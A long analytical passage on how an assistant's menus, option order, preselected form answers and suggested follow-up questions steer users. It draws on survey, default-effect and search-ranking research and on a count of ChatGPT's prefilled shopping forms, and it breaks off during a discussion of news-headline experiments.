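A serious drawback of open questions is that many people don't answer them. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examined 92 open questions from online surveys between 2018 and 2021. On average, about 18% of people skipped them, compared with 1% to 2% for closed questions. People were more likely to skip a question if they were answering on a phone or tablet, or if it needed more thought. Only 3% of Democrats and Democratic leaners declined to say whom they wanted as the party's candidate in 2020, while 52% of those asked what else would do a lot to reduce inequality between Black and White people skipped the question.

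An assistant that replaces its menu with "What would you like to know about your sleep?" may lose some users who would have clicked on something useful. The loss could be greatest among beginners, who would have to think hardest to answer. "What is a bad night like for you?" should be easier, because users can answer from experience.

People who do answer may still say too little. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) notes that open answers are less biased by suggestions but vary more in effort and detail. When asked to explain a prediction about inflation, for example, one person may describe each step of their reasoning while another says only that they used their knowledge of economics. An assistant that gets the reply "just badly" to its question about bad nights has a similar problem, and it might have learned more by listing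 two answers to choose from.

But the loss of respondents isn't always so large. In *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020) found that fewer than 8% of non-voters interviewed face to face about the 2013 German election didn't answer an open question about why they weren't voting. Haaland and colleagues cite an earlier study by the political scientist John Geer in which almost everyone answered, and those who didn't were uninterested in the subject rather than unable to express themselves. Lack of interest may be less of a problem with assistant users, since they chose the subject themselves.

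Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. So the 43% who named an unlisted issue in the 2008 poll were probably raising something that mattered to them, which a list would have missed.

Silber and colleagues see more agreement between the two forms than the most striking examples suggest. They point out that Schuman's experiments got reasonable and informative results from both, and that a later web survey about the biggest problems facing the internet produced similar rankings either way. But rankings can be similar even when less common answers are lost. In the 2008 poll, the economy came ahead of the other four listed issues in both versions, even though the list nearly eliminated answers outside the five. A designer can use a menu to learn which subject is most popular,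 but not to find out what the menu has missed.

Their own results suggest that the form of a question matters less when people are explaining something they have already done. Non-voters' open explanations generally matched their answers to related closed questions, and the match was closer after the election than before it, when they had to imagine not voting. Similarly, an assistant user who has a definite problem may give much the same answer with or without a list of options, while one who is still working out what the problem is may depend more on the list.

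The strongest contrary example also comes from the US census. A question about Hispanic origin gave examples of specific groups, and more people reported a specific origin as a result. The increase included groups that weren't among the examples. Martin thinks the examples showed people what kind of answer to give.

Examples helped unlisted groups here but seem to have hurt them in the ancestry question. A likely reason is that many people have several ancestries and have to decide which to report, so an example can influence the choice. Someone whose family comes from El Salvador usually knows it and only needs to understand that "Salvadoran" is the sort of answer required. If this is right, examples should do little harm when an assistant asks for a fact, such as the model of a phone, and more harm when it asks what the user wants to talk about. Pew Research Center also treats facts differently.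 It recommends no more than four or five answers for most questions, but its standard question on religion has more than twelve, and most people find their own easily.

### How far assistants resemble surveys

Assistant users should depend less on the options they are offered than survey respondents do. Users have a goal and have to live with a poor answer, whereas respondents report an opinion to a stranger and usually lose nothing if it fits them badly. Users also chose the subject and, in most cases, wrote a request before they saw any options. If the menu leads them to the wrong answer, they can go back and type what they meant, whereas a survey interviewer moves on. An assistant can also write its options after reading the request, so they should fit better than a list that thousands of people share.

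But a goal doesn't always make people careful. The paid searchers who had to find a particular product still contradicted its description in more than one reply in ten, although the wrong replies made their search longer. Users also often have more reason than respondents to defer to a list. Voters know best what mattered to their vote, but a person who asks about a medical problem usually assumes the assistant knows more than they do, and may take its options for an expert's selection.

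Unlike a survey answer, the option a user picks also affects the assistant's next reply. Haaland and colleagues advise against showing a list of reasons on the same screen as a decision, because reading the list might change what people decide. Assistants show their menus just when the user is making such a decision, about what to ask.

The best argument for the comparison is that the survey effects didn't originate in surveys. Schaeffer and Presser point out that people bring to an interview the social norms and habits of mind they learned elsewhere, including the norms of ordinary conversation. They have every reason to do the same with an assistant. If anything, talking to an assistant that adapts to what the user says is more like ordinary conversation than answering an interviewer who has to read out a script.

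The mechanisms should carry over to different degrees. Presupposition depends on how people understand language, so having a goal helps only if the user knows that the question presupposes something false. Someone who has never taken a sleeping pill will notice the mistake in "Which sleeping pill do you take?" Someone who wakes exhausted after eight hours may not notice that "What is stopping you from getting enough sleep?" presupposes that they sleep too little.

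Range effects should persist where users don't know what is normal. A shopper with exactly £300 to spend has little need for the price ranges in a form, but one who doesn't know what a decent mattress costs may use them as a guide. The effect may do more damage here than in a survey of television hours, where it makes a statistic inaccurate, because the budget the shopper takes from the form determines which mattresses they see.

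Part-set cueing should also occur with AI assistants, since memory works the same way whoever is asking, but it threatens only the user's later questions. The user has already written their first request, but they may forget what they were going to ask second or third, especially if those questions were only half-formed. Surveys provide little evidence of how long the effect would last, because respondents don't normally return to a question after answering it. A user might remember the missing question a minute later, in which case the menu would only have delayed it.

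How strongly users assume that the listed answers are the kind wanted probably depends most on the design. The assumption should be strong when an agent stops work until it gets a reply, because the user is then in much the same position as a survey respondent. It should be weaker for suggested follow-ups under a complete answer, which users can ignore. Typing also takes effort, which gives users a reason to accept an option that is just good enough.

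Survey evidence is therefore a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. In the 2008 poll, about four in five people gave up an unlisted answer. The effect is probably smaller for users who arrive with a precise question, but it may be closer to that size for those who arrive with a vague complaint and wait for the assistant to tell them their choices.

### What this means for the sleep menu

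The subjects missing from the sleep menu, which listed medication, habits and medical causes, would probably not all suffer equally from being left out.

A user who came to ask about cost has the question ready and can type it. The main risks are that they forget it while reading about habits, or assume from the list that the assistant deals only with medical matters. An "Other" field might reduce the second risk by showing that other subjects are welcome.

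Parents of a new baby and people who work nights, by contrast, are unlikely to forget why they sleep badly, but they may click on "habits" because it looks close enough to their situation. They might then get advice to go to bed at the same time every evening, which is useless to someone who starts work at 10 p.m. An "Other" field wouldn't help much because nothing appears to be missing. An assistant that knew only that these users had clicked on "habits" would also have no reason to think the option was wrong for them.

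Few people would ask whether it is safe to drive after a bad night's sleep, whether they saw no menu or one without that question. Leaving it out therefore steers almost no one, by the definition of steering, but adding it could make a large difference, as listing the computer did in Schuman and Scott's study. Choosing options by how often people type them fills the menu with questions that many users would have asked anyway, when listing a subject helps most if it matters to many people but occurs to few of them. Popularity is still useful for choosing the answers to a clarifying question, because users whose answer is missing are sent to the wrong advice, but it is a poor guide to what a beginner needs to hear about.

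The third option is harder to word. Replacing "medical causes" with "sleep apnoea" would probably attract more of the people who have apnoea without knowing it. It might also make everyone less likely to think of other causes, such as restless legs or the side effects of a medicine, just as mentioning a knife makes people less likely to think of poison. The broad label avoids that problem, but users have to work out for themselves what it includes, and someone who has never heard of apnoea can't.

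Similarly, if an assistant asks whether someone has trouble falling asleep or wakes at night, people who sleep through and are still tired have a fair chance of noticing that neither option fits, because they know what their nights are like. Asking whether the cause is stress or caffeine is riskier, even with an "Other" field, because most people don't know why they sleep badly, which may be why they asked. Someone who needs a test for apnoea could easily choose "stress" because it sounds plausible, and the assistant would then give them advice about stress.

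## The order of options and answers selected in advance

When an assistant asks whether stress, caffeine or noise is keeping someone awake, it has to list one of them first, and its designer can also select one in advance. Both the order and the preselection can change which answer people pick. In a short on-screen menu, order usually has a small effect. A preselected answer can have a much larger one, though researchers disagree about how much published studies exaggerate effects of this kind.

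### Why people stop at an early option

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of experiments on questionnaires, divides answering a question into four steps. People interpret the question, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the options. Doing this properly is tiring, so people often satisfice, meaning they settle for the first acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one.

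In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps, but carelessly. Someone might remember a stressful week and click "stress" without considering the coffee they drink every evening. In strong satisficing, people skip the memory and judgement steps and choose something that sounds reasonable, taking a cue from the wording if there is one. They might click "stress" because it is what people usually say.

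When options are listed on a screen, weak satisficing makes people more likely to choose one near the top, an effect called primacy. They start there and tend to look for reasons to accept each option rather than reject it. Since most listed options are reasonable, they soon find one that will do. By the third or fourth option, they have either stopped reading or are distracted by thoughts about the earlier ones.

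When someone reads the options aloud, each new one cuts short the listener's thinking about the one before. The listener gets a pause only after the last option, so it gets the most thought, and it is also the freshest in memory. This usually produces recency, an advantage for the last option. For options that don't form a scale, Krosnick found that every order effect in studies with written lists was primacy, an advantage for early options, while nearly every order effect in studies with spoken lists was recency.

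A company that uses the same menu for its text and voice assistants may therefore favour an option in one and disadvantage it in the other. Some users read and listen at once. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), people who use plugins in a voice conversation can follow written responses in the chat as they talk. The direction of any order effect would then depend on whether the user was mainly reading or listening, which the designer may not know.

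Order may affect options that form a scale, such as price bands, differently. Many people would accept any of several neighbouring answers and take the first of these they come to, whether they read or hear the options. The two studies of spoken rating scales that Krosnick cites both found that people favoured the earlier options. If prices work the same way, a voice assistant that starts with the cheapest band will record lower budgets than one that starts with the most expensive. The telephone question about family income fits this pattern, since people reported lower incomes when the amounts went up than when they went down.

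Satisficing should be more common when a question is hard, or when people are less able or less motivated to answer it. Most of the evidence supports this. Order effects were stronger among people with more limited cognitive skills, and one early study found them stronger when questions were harder and people were tired. In another experiment, a strong recency effect disappeared when people had already answered questions on the same topic, presumably because they had begun to think about it. Order may therefore affect choices more in a menu at the start of a conversation than in one that appears after several messages.

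Krosnick and Schuman were surprised to find that order effects were no stronger among people who were less certain of their opinions or thought the topic less important. Designers shouldn't assume that users who care about the answer will read the whole menu.

Moving an option also changes what people compare it with. "Noise" may seem a weak explanation directly after "stress", which most people find plausible, but a better one after something far-fetched. Extra attention can hurt an implausible option, because people may think about it longer and still find nothing in its favour. Appearing first on a screen usually helps an option, but it can't make people choose one that obviously doesn't fit.

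### How large the effect is

*When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) measured order effects in Pew Research Center's online surveys. Across 40 select-all questions in 21 surveys, the share of people who ticked whichever option they saw first was on average 3 percentage points higher than the share who ticked whichever they saw last. The difference was 15 points on one question, which asked people to pick the personal traits that described them well; 57% ticked the trait at the top and 42% the one at the bottom.

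Pew also ran experiments in which some people ticked items on a list and others answered yes or no to each item in turn.

| Subject of the question | First option's lead over the last, as a list | The same, with a yes or no to each item |
|---|---|---|
| Bad experiences in the family | 6.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Bad experiences of one's own | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Personal traits | 14.4 points | −1.4 points |
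| Political traits | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The personal traits stand out, perhaps because such descriptions are vague. Most people can find some reason to call themselves honourable or dutiful, whereas losing a home to foreclosure is a matter of fact. Lau and Kennedy note that the form of a question generally affects vague attitudes more than concrete experiences. If the same is true of assistants, the order of options would affect answers to "What matters most to you in a washing machine?" more than answers to "How many people live in your home?" But the political traits showed almost no effect, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

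The effect in an assistant's menu could be larger or smaller than Pew's 3-point average. That average comes from select-all questions, where people who tick the first option can still tick the last. Most assistant menus allow only one answer, so a user who settles for the first option gives up the others. Pew also left out questions with three or fewer items, and many assistant menus are that short. A short list gives people less time to tire, which should weaken the effect.

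When users can tick several answers, as in a test Google ran in September, they may leave out some that apply to them. In Pew's 2018 experiment with 4,581 adults, people ticked fewer bad experiences on a list than they reported when asked about each one. 36% ticked that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, but 52% said so when they had to answer yes or no. The average gap across twelve items was 8 percentage points. Lau and Kennedy consider the higher figures more accurate, since few people would invent such experiences. An assistant should not assume that a user doesn't care about an option they left unticked. A shopper who ticks "quiet" and "cheap" may also want a machine that uses little electricity.

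### What randomising does and does not do

The standard remedy is to show the options in a random order for each user. This spreads the advantage of being listed first across all the options, but it doesn't make users read more carefully.

In the earlier worked example, 70% of users meant A, 10% meant B and 20% meant C. Suppose the menu lists all three, and one user in ten clicks the first option while the rest choose correctly. Listing an option first then raises its share of clicks by 10 percentage points, which is more than the average effect Pew found but less than the largest.

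| Order of the menu | Clicks on A, B and C | Users who get the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 73%, 9%, 18% | 3% |
| B always first | 63%, 19%, 18% | 9% |
| C always first | 63%, 9%, 28% | 8% |
| Random | 66%, 12%, 21% | 7% |

Randomising the order avoids the worst fixed order, but it sends more than twice as many users to the wrong answer as always putting A first. A careless click on the first option is usually right when that option is what most people mean. Randomising also doesn't give an accurate count of what people mean, because careless clicks fall equally on all three options. A therefore looks less popular in the log than it is, and B and C look more popular.

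If the aim is only to find out what someone meant, putting the most likely meaning first is better for users. But designers can't learn which meaning is most likely from clicks on a menu with a fixed order, because the top option gets extra clicks for its position. Software that ranks options by clicks may then keep it there. Typed requests and clicks from a trial with random orders are better sources. Randomising the order suits options that should get equal treatment, such as rival products or opposing views on a political question.

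In this example, even the worst order does less harm than leaving C off the menu. If a fitting answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one 2, always putting B first lowers the average value per user by 0.7 points, randomising the order lowers it by 0.5, and omitting C lowers it by 1.6. If the order effect were 3 percentage points instead of 10, the worst order would lower the average by about 0.2.

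Shuffling doesn't suit every list. Price bands in random order would be hard to read, though a designer can list them from low to high for half the users and from high to low for the rest. People who often see the same menu may also have learned where each option is, and would have to search for it again if the order changed.

In 64,800 trials described by Columbia Business School, language models chose the first option 64.29% of the time. When the researchers combined answers to several randomised prompts, the figure fell to 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama, Meta's language model, although the individual choices were still biased. Developers who test a menu with a language model playing the user, as several studies of clarifying questions did, should therefore vary the order of the options, or they may mistake the model's bias toward the first option for a human preference.

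### Why search rankings are a different case

Experiments on search engines have found much larger effects of order. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, recruited 3,600 people online, mostly Americans, shortly before the 2015 British election. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband and said which they would vote for. They then researched the two men on a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and said again how they would vote.

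Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, half favouring each candidate, spread over five pages of results. Some people saw the pages that most favoured Cameron first and those that most favoured Miliband last, while others saw the reverse order. A neutral group saw results that alternated between the two candidates.

Among people who saw a biased order and no warning, the number who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. This is a percentage of the candidate's initial supporters, so if half the group had supported him at first, about 70% would have afterwards.

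Epstein and colleagues also tested warnings. The increase was 22.1% with a banner saying that the results were biased towards a named candidate, and 13.8% when a label beside each result also showed whom it favoured. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked results, which may explain why the labels helped. Only alternating the results prevented the shift.

Among people who were given no warning, those who noticed the bias on their own moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't (67.9% against 36.8%). Only about 8% showed that they had noticed, and they may have differed in other ways, so noticing may not have caused the larger shift. Still, designers have no reason to assume that noticing a biased arrangement protects users from it.

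These figures are a poor guide to how much the order of a menu of questions affects users. The search results contained evidence about the choice the researchers measured, so people who read only the first few pages saw one side's case before they voted. A user who clicks "medication" because it comes first in a sleep menu has only chosen a subject, without reading one side of an argument about it.

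The task also made it easy to miss half the evidence. Participants shown a biased order had to pass fifteen results that favoured one candidate before they reached any for the other, and they couldn't change the search terms. By contrast, a user can read a menu of four questions in a few seconds and type a different one. The participants also had little reason to resist, since most couldn't vote in the election and on average they rated their familiarity with Miliband at 2.8 out of 10.

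A series of suggested questions can come closer to a ranking of evidence. Suppose an answer about a sleeping pill is followed by questions about how quickly it works, how well it works, where to buy it and, last, the risk of dependence. A user who asks only the first two will have read mostly favourable information about the pill, even if every answer is accurate. Randomising the order would move the dependence question up for some users but leave it last for others. Alternating benefits and risks, as the neutral search results alternated candidates, would show everyone some of both early on.

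### Why a ticked answer tends to stay ticked

Researchers call a pre-selected answer a default. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were not donors unless they chose to be, and 42% agreed to donate. For another group the default was to be a donor, and 82% stayed with it. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% chose to donate.

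Measuring steering requires the third group as a baseline. Compared with the 79% who agreed to donate in that group, the share was only 3 points higher when people were donors by default, but 37 points lower when they were non-donors by default. Most people in the experiment were apparently willing to donate, so a donor default could change few people's choices. High acceptance of a pre-selected answer can mean that it steers people strongly or that it suits most of them.

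Johnson and Goldstein offer three explanations for default effects, one of which is effort. Keeping a default requires no action, while changing it means reading the options, deciding and clicking. Even a small effort may stop someone without a firm preference from making a change. Users submit a ticked answer with the form unless they remove it, but they have to accept and send a message that Codex suggests.

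People may also take a default as advice, assuming that whoever set it thinks it is the right choice, or that it suits most people. This seems especially likely with an assistant, because users have usually come to it for advice. Someone who doesn't know whether they need running shoes for beginners may take a preselected "beginner" option as the assistant's judgement, even if the assistant has no information about their running.

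Krosnick's account of satisficing supports the same conclusion. It holds that people who don't want to think about a question look for an answer they could defend, and an answer the assistant suggested is easy to defend. They also tend to agree with statements regardless of content. Across ten studies, an average of 52% agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, so some people must have been willing to accept either version. Giving users a form with every answer already ticked is much like asking them to confirm a list of statements about themselves.

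The remaining explanation is that people judge gains and losses from the default, and usually give losses more weight. Suppose a shopper values the better quality of a more expensive pair of shoes at £20, but the pair costs £30 more. With no default, the cheaper pair is the better choice. If the higher price band is already ticked, switching to the lower one saves £30 but gives up £20 of quality. A shopper who feels losses twice as strongly as gains counts that loss as £40 and keeps the default. If the lower band is ticked instead, switching to the higher one gains £20 of quality, but the extra £30 feels like £60, so the same shopper keeps that default too.

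These explanations imply different remedies. Making the other options easier to click would reduce the effort of changing the answer, but the implied advice would remain. Adding "we picked this at random" would weaken the implied advice, but people who keep the preselected answer to save effort would still keep it. A designer can't tell which explanation applies just by counting how many people keep that answer.

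### How strong defaults are

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four where people had to sign up as organ donors, about 4% to 28% were on record as consenting, compared with about 86% to nearly 100% in the seven that presumed consent unless people objected. But the countries differed in other ways, and consent on record doesn't always lead to a donation. After allowing for some of those differences, they found that presumed consent was associated with only about 16% more donations. Similarly, a shopping assistant that selects a budget in advance could collect thousands of identical answers without an equally large change in what people buy.

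*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In a choice between two options, this is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 50% to 77% by making it the default. Results varied widely. Most studies found that people chose an option more often when it was the default, several found no significant effect, and two found the opposite.

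They found that defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on other kinds, and smaller effects on environmental choices. Defaults also worked better when people took them as advice or as the status quo. A shopping assistant that ticks answers for its users is influencing consumer choices, and users probably take the ticked answers as advice or as the status quo. But the studies covered other products and settings, so their average effect is not a measure of the effect in a chat form.

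A wider dispute concerns nudges, which change how choices are presented without removing options or changing prices. Examples include defaults, reminders and clearer labels. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, after correcting an error in their original estimate. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that find none.

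The psychologist Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. (This is a different Maier from the one who studied new uses for car features.) They estimated how many weak results were missing and adjusted the average effect to include them, which lowered it to 0.04, or almost nothing. But the effects still varied a great deal, so some nudges may work well.

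DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the bias from selective publication by obtaining the full records of two American organisations that test nudges for government bodies. The records covered 126 trials, published or not, with about 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

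| Research | What it covers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | 58 studies of defaults | 0.68 standard deviations |
| Mertens and colleagues | More than 200 studies of many kinds of nudge, including defaults | 0.43 standard deviations |
| Maximilian Maier and colleagues | The same studies as Mertens, corrected for publication bias | 0.04 standard deviations |
| DellaVigna and Linos | Trials in academic journals | 8.7 percentage points |
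| DellaVigna and Linos | Government trials, few if any of which changed a default | 1.4 percentage points |

The government trials mostly tested things like the wording of letters and reminders, which people have to read and act on, while a default takes effect when people do nothing. The figure of 0.04 averages defaults with many other methods. The low figures therefore don't show that defaults are weak. But the dispute gives reason to doubt the size of the 0.68, since researchers and journals can be just as selective about studies of defaults. Ticking an answer in advance will probably increase the number of people who submit it, but only a test in a particular assistant can show how large the increase is there.

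### ChatGPT's completed forms

The most detailed count of pre-selected answers in an assistant's forms comes from Rankscale, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, including a feature that records these forms. Ptacek, its chief executive, reports that Rankscale collected 7,313 ChatGPT answers to 765 buying prompts in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States on 20 and 21 October 2026, and that 79.4% of the answers came with a form. According to the article's headline, the form appears before any recommendation, but the article defines it as appearing under an answer, so users can read something before deciding whether to fill it in.

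The forms had an average of 4.4 questions, and 87.1% of the forms included one about budget. ChatGPT had ticked an answer to 99.4% of the choice questions, and it had filled in every answer on 86.5% of the forms before users saw them. Nearly 800 forms were incomplete, but only about 150 choice questions were left unticked, so most of the gaps were presumably free-text boxes.

The answers ticked in advance describe an imaginary buyer, who differs by country. For running shoes, all 24 British forms had running on roads and pavements ticked, 25 of 28 German forms had beginner ticked, and 24 of 27 American forms had a budget of $100 to $150 ticked. PlayStation 5 was ticked on 80 of 85 video game forms. About nine in ten budget questions had the middle price band ticked.

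That choice gives the middle band two advantages. As with the television scales, the middle looks normal, and Krosnick notes that some people place themselves near it regardless of the labels. Ticking it in advance adds the effect of a default. If most shoppers submit the middle band, that alone doesn't show whether they did so because it suited them, looked normal or was already ticked.

Even if each preselected answer is right for most users, the full set can be wrong for many of them. Suppose a form has four preselected answers, each right for 80% of users, and that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. All four would then be right for only 41% of users. If each were right for 90%, all four would be right for 66%. In practice, some answers go together, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

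A wrong guess about budget may affect more than the price range. OpenAI explains in its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that ChatGPT focuses more on price if a user gives a budget, and may focus on other things if they don't. If a runner asked for shoes that wouldn't hurt their knees, never mentioned money, and submitted a pre-selected budget, ChatGPT could give more weight to price. Users who overlook the pre-selected answer have no reason to suspect that it changed the recommendation.

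A form with answers already selected does let users see and correct what ChatGPT has assumed about them, whereas an ordinary answer may rest on the same assumptions without mentioning them. Someone who runs on forest trails, for example, can change a preselected answer of "roads and pavements". Preselected answers may also give beginners a sensible starting point when they don't know what decent shoes cost. These benefits depend on users checking the answers, and they have little reason to if they can submit the form without reading it.

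Some ticks may also be based on the assistant's memory of the user. When OpenAI announced shopping research, it said that ChatGPT could use what it remembered about a person, such as an interest in gaming, to tailor its help with a new laptop. If its forms draw on memory too, a tick could reflect a fact the user once gave, an inference from earlier conversations, or an assumption about buyers in general. Users can't correct a tick sensibly without knowing which of these it reflects. Someone buying a gift, for example, should probably reject an answer about themselves even if it is accurate.

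Rankscale's count is useful evidence of what ChatGPT displayed, but it doesn't show how people responded to the forms. The company chose the prompts and sent them through its own software, so 79.4% isn't the share of ordinary shopping conversations that include a form. The share also varied by subject, from 94.0% for data governance software to 48.0% for government services, so a different mix of prompts would have produced a different overall share. Rankscale also has a commercial reason to make the forms seem important, since it sells a way to track them.

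On 7 October, two weeks before Rankscale's count, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 with "Intelligent UI", which lets ChatGPT add interactive elements to its answers. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, reports from a company briefing that these include buttons and forms, and that ChatGPT determines when an answer needs them. If this feature produced the forms Rankscale counted, the count measured a new feature that OpenAI may still be adjusting.

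OpenAI's announcement of shopping research, its shopping help page and its release note on Intelligent UI don't mention pre-selected answers or how many users keep them. Even if OpenAI published that number, measuring how much pre-selected answers steer users would require giving some users the same form with nothing selected.

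## How suggested follow-ups change the next question

A suggested follow-up appears when the user has an answer and could stop, so it can change whether people ask again as well as what they ask. Direct evidence on this is more limited than the survey evidence on lists of answers, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related subjects such as headlines, search engines and writing tools.

### How much asking passes through suggestions

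Two reports give a figure of 40% for Perplexity, but it means something different in each. Citing the trade magazine Adweek, Goodwin writes in *Perplexity plans to sell ads* that related questions, Perplexity's name for its suggested follow-ups, "account for 40% of Perplexity's queries". In an interview for S&P Global's *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024), Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, mentioned the related questions and then said, "Forty percent of questions have a follow-up question."

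Suppose people ask Perplexity 100 questions. In Goodwin's version, 40 of them came from clicking a suggestion. In Shevelenko's version, people asked another question after 40 of them, so 40 of the 100 were follow-ups, but people may have typed many of those. If they typed half, the click share (the proportion of messages that come from picking an option) would be 20%. It could reach 40% only if nobody typed a follow-up.

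Both reports were about Perplexity's plan to sell advertisers a place among the related questions, so their figures probably come from the same internal statistic. S&P Global edited its transcript, and Shevelenko may have explained the statistic more clearly to Adweek, so the wording isn't enough to tell which version is right. The 40% figure is safer to treat as an upper limit. It is also old, from when Perplexity handled about 180 million queries a month.

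Newer figures are scarce, partly because companies keep them private. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes a week-long test of suggested questions in Baidu's search assistant but leaves out the actual click rates, in line with company policy. It reports only that click rates rose by an average of 63%, 24% and 42% on three tasks, compared with an earlier model. A 63% rise could be from 1% to 1.6%, or from 20% to 33%.

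Accepted closing offers are harder to count than clicks, because users can accept an offer without saying yes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 1,796 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It found 395 proposals for how the assistant would proceed, about one for every 24 replies. Conversations often continued as proposed without the user explicitly agreeing. If an assistant offers to compare prices and the user writes "my budget is £300", a program that looks for "yes" will miss the acceptance.

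### What company tests compare

Companies run large experiments on suggestions, but mainly to decide which ones to show. *What to Edit Next* (2026) reports a 14-day test in the image tool of the Qwen app, an assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba, with millions of users in each group. Every group, including the control group, saw three suggested edits, so the test can show that one way of writing suggestions works better than another, but not what people would have requested without any.

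*IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) studies conversation starters, which are suggested first messages. Among other things, it measures the share of active users who start a conversation, either by clicking a starter or by typing their own message. If that share stayed level, clicks could still have replaced typed messages one for one.

Tests of suggested questions can show that they narrow the range of questions users ask as a group. Software that learns only from clicks on past suggestions gets no information about questions it never offered. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) tried to fix this by also training its conversation starters on what users had typed. The number of different starters that people clicked rose by 56.5%, while the share of people who used starters rose by only 0.54%. The old starters had apparently limited the range of questions, though this measure would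 count two wordings of the same question as different.

### Hints, summaries and links

*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024), an online experiment in Japan, included people who saw no suggestions. It recruited 300 people and analysed results from 282. Participants imagined that their city was considering a policy, such as making doggy bags available at restaurants, and questioned a chatbot about it. They then wrote down whether they supported the policy and why. Each person did this for three policies. The text box already contained a first question asking for an overview.

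The experiment compared four versions of the chatbot. The plain version only answered the question. The summary version added a line on why one kind of person might support the policy and another on why someone else might oppose it. The hint version mentioned that such people existed but did not give their reasons. The link version gave the same hints, with links users could click to ask for each person's opinion, and every opinion ended with more hints and links.

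| Version | Questions per task | Time per task | Share of known perspectives in the final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 3.5 | 567 seconds | 42.1% |
| Summaries | about 3.5 | 532 seconds | 47.1% |
| Hints | 4.3 | 680 seconds | 47.0% |
| Hints with links | 5.0 | 574 seconds | no clear difference from plain |

People therefore asked about 20% more questions with hints than with plain answers, and they had to think of and type those questions themselves. But the hint version gave them less information than the summary version, so they may have asked more out of curiosity or because a less complete answer left them with more to ask. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were less likely to ask a follow-up when an answer included sources or explanations, and tended to ask one when they doubted or disagreed with the answer.

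The final opinions also don't show that hints work better than summaries. Only the hint version did significantly better than the plain one, in the statistical sense, but the summary version's average was slightly higher than the hint version's. Stating each side in one line may help people form a rounded opinion as well as hinting at both sides does, and it took them two and a half minutes less.

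The link version comes closest to measuring how much suggestions displace typed questions. Its users clicked 3.55 links and typed 2.04 questions per task. These figures add up to 5.59, not the reported total of 4.96, and the article doesn't explain the gap. If the total and the click count are right, people typed only 1.41 questions. Either way, they typed 40% to 60% fewer questions than users of the plain version.

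That drop probably overstates displacement, since some people would have typed the same questions they clicked. The experiment didn't compare the subjects of the typed questions across groups, so it can't show how many questions disappeared. Some people may have had no questions of their own to displace. One participant relied on the links because they hadn't come up with any new questions.

Offering both sides also didn't guarantee that people looked at both. One user of the link version decided on a position first and then searched for material to support it. 63% of people with the link version said they had considered various perspectives, compared with 35% of those with the plain version, but their written opinions don't clearly support this.

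In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) tested reminders that don't name a subject, such as a prompt to consider perspectives the user has overlooked. They assigned 146 people to research one of two topics with or without the reminders. The reminders widened the range of questions people typed about whether students should listen to music during exams. For the other topic, a social media ban for under-16s, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

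### When people type the next question themselves

Suggested follow-ups can also influence people who don't click on any of them, such as a user who sees the word "medication" and then types a question about sleeping pills. Research on news headlines comes close to isolating this effect, because a headline isn't a ready-made question, so readers have to write the next search themselves.

In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) had 600 Americans search for news six times in a row. Each time, people typed a search, saw three real headlines and chose one before searching again. A control group saw the top three results. Five other groups saw headlines of a single type where possible, such as stories about conflict, political strategy or one particular event.

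Across all groups, Poudel and colleagues attribute 65% of the direction of the next search to the person's previous search and 35% to the headline they chose. These percentages are each factor's share of the combined weights in a statistical model (0.73 and 0.40). They don't mean that headlines changed 35% of searches, and they would add up to 100% even if the two factors together explained little of the next search.

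People also chose the headlines themselves, so someone who searches for "bike lanes", picks a story about helmets and then searches for "helmet law" may already have had helmets in mind. The researchers compared the real pairs of headlines and searches with pairs made by shuffling the headlines among searches. The real pairs were more alike, but only by 0.036 on a scale where identical texts score 1, and the reader's existing interests could explain that difference too.

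The comparison of headline types is firmer evidence because the researchers assigned people to the types at random. When people saw headlines about conflict or strategy, their next searches had less in common with the headline they had chosen than the control group's did. Such stories may turn people's attention elsewhere. The headlines may also have matched the search less well, since the researchers picked them from the top 50 results, while the control group saw the top three.

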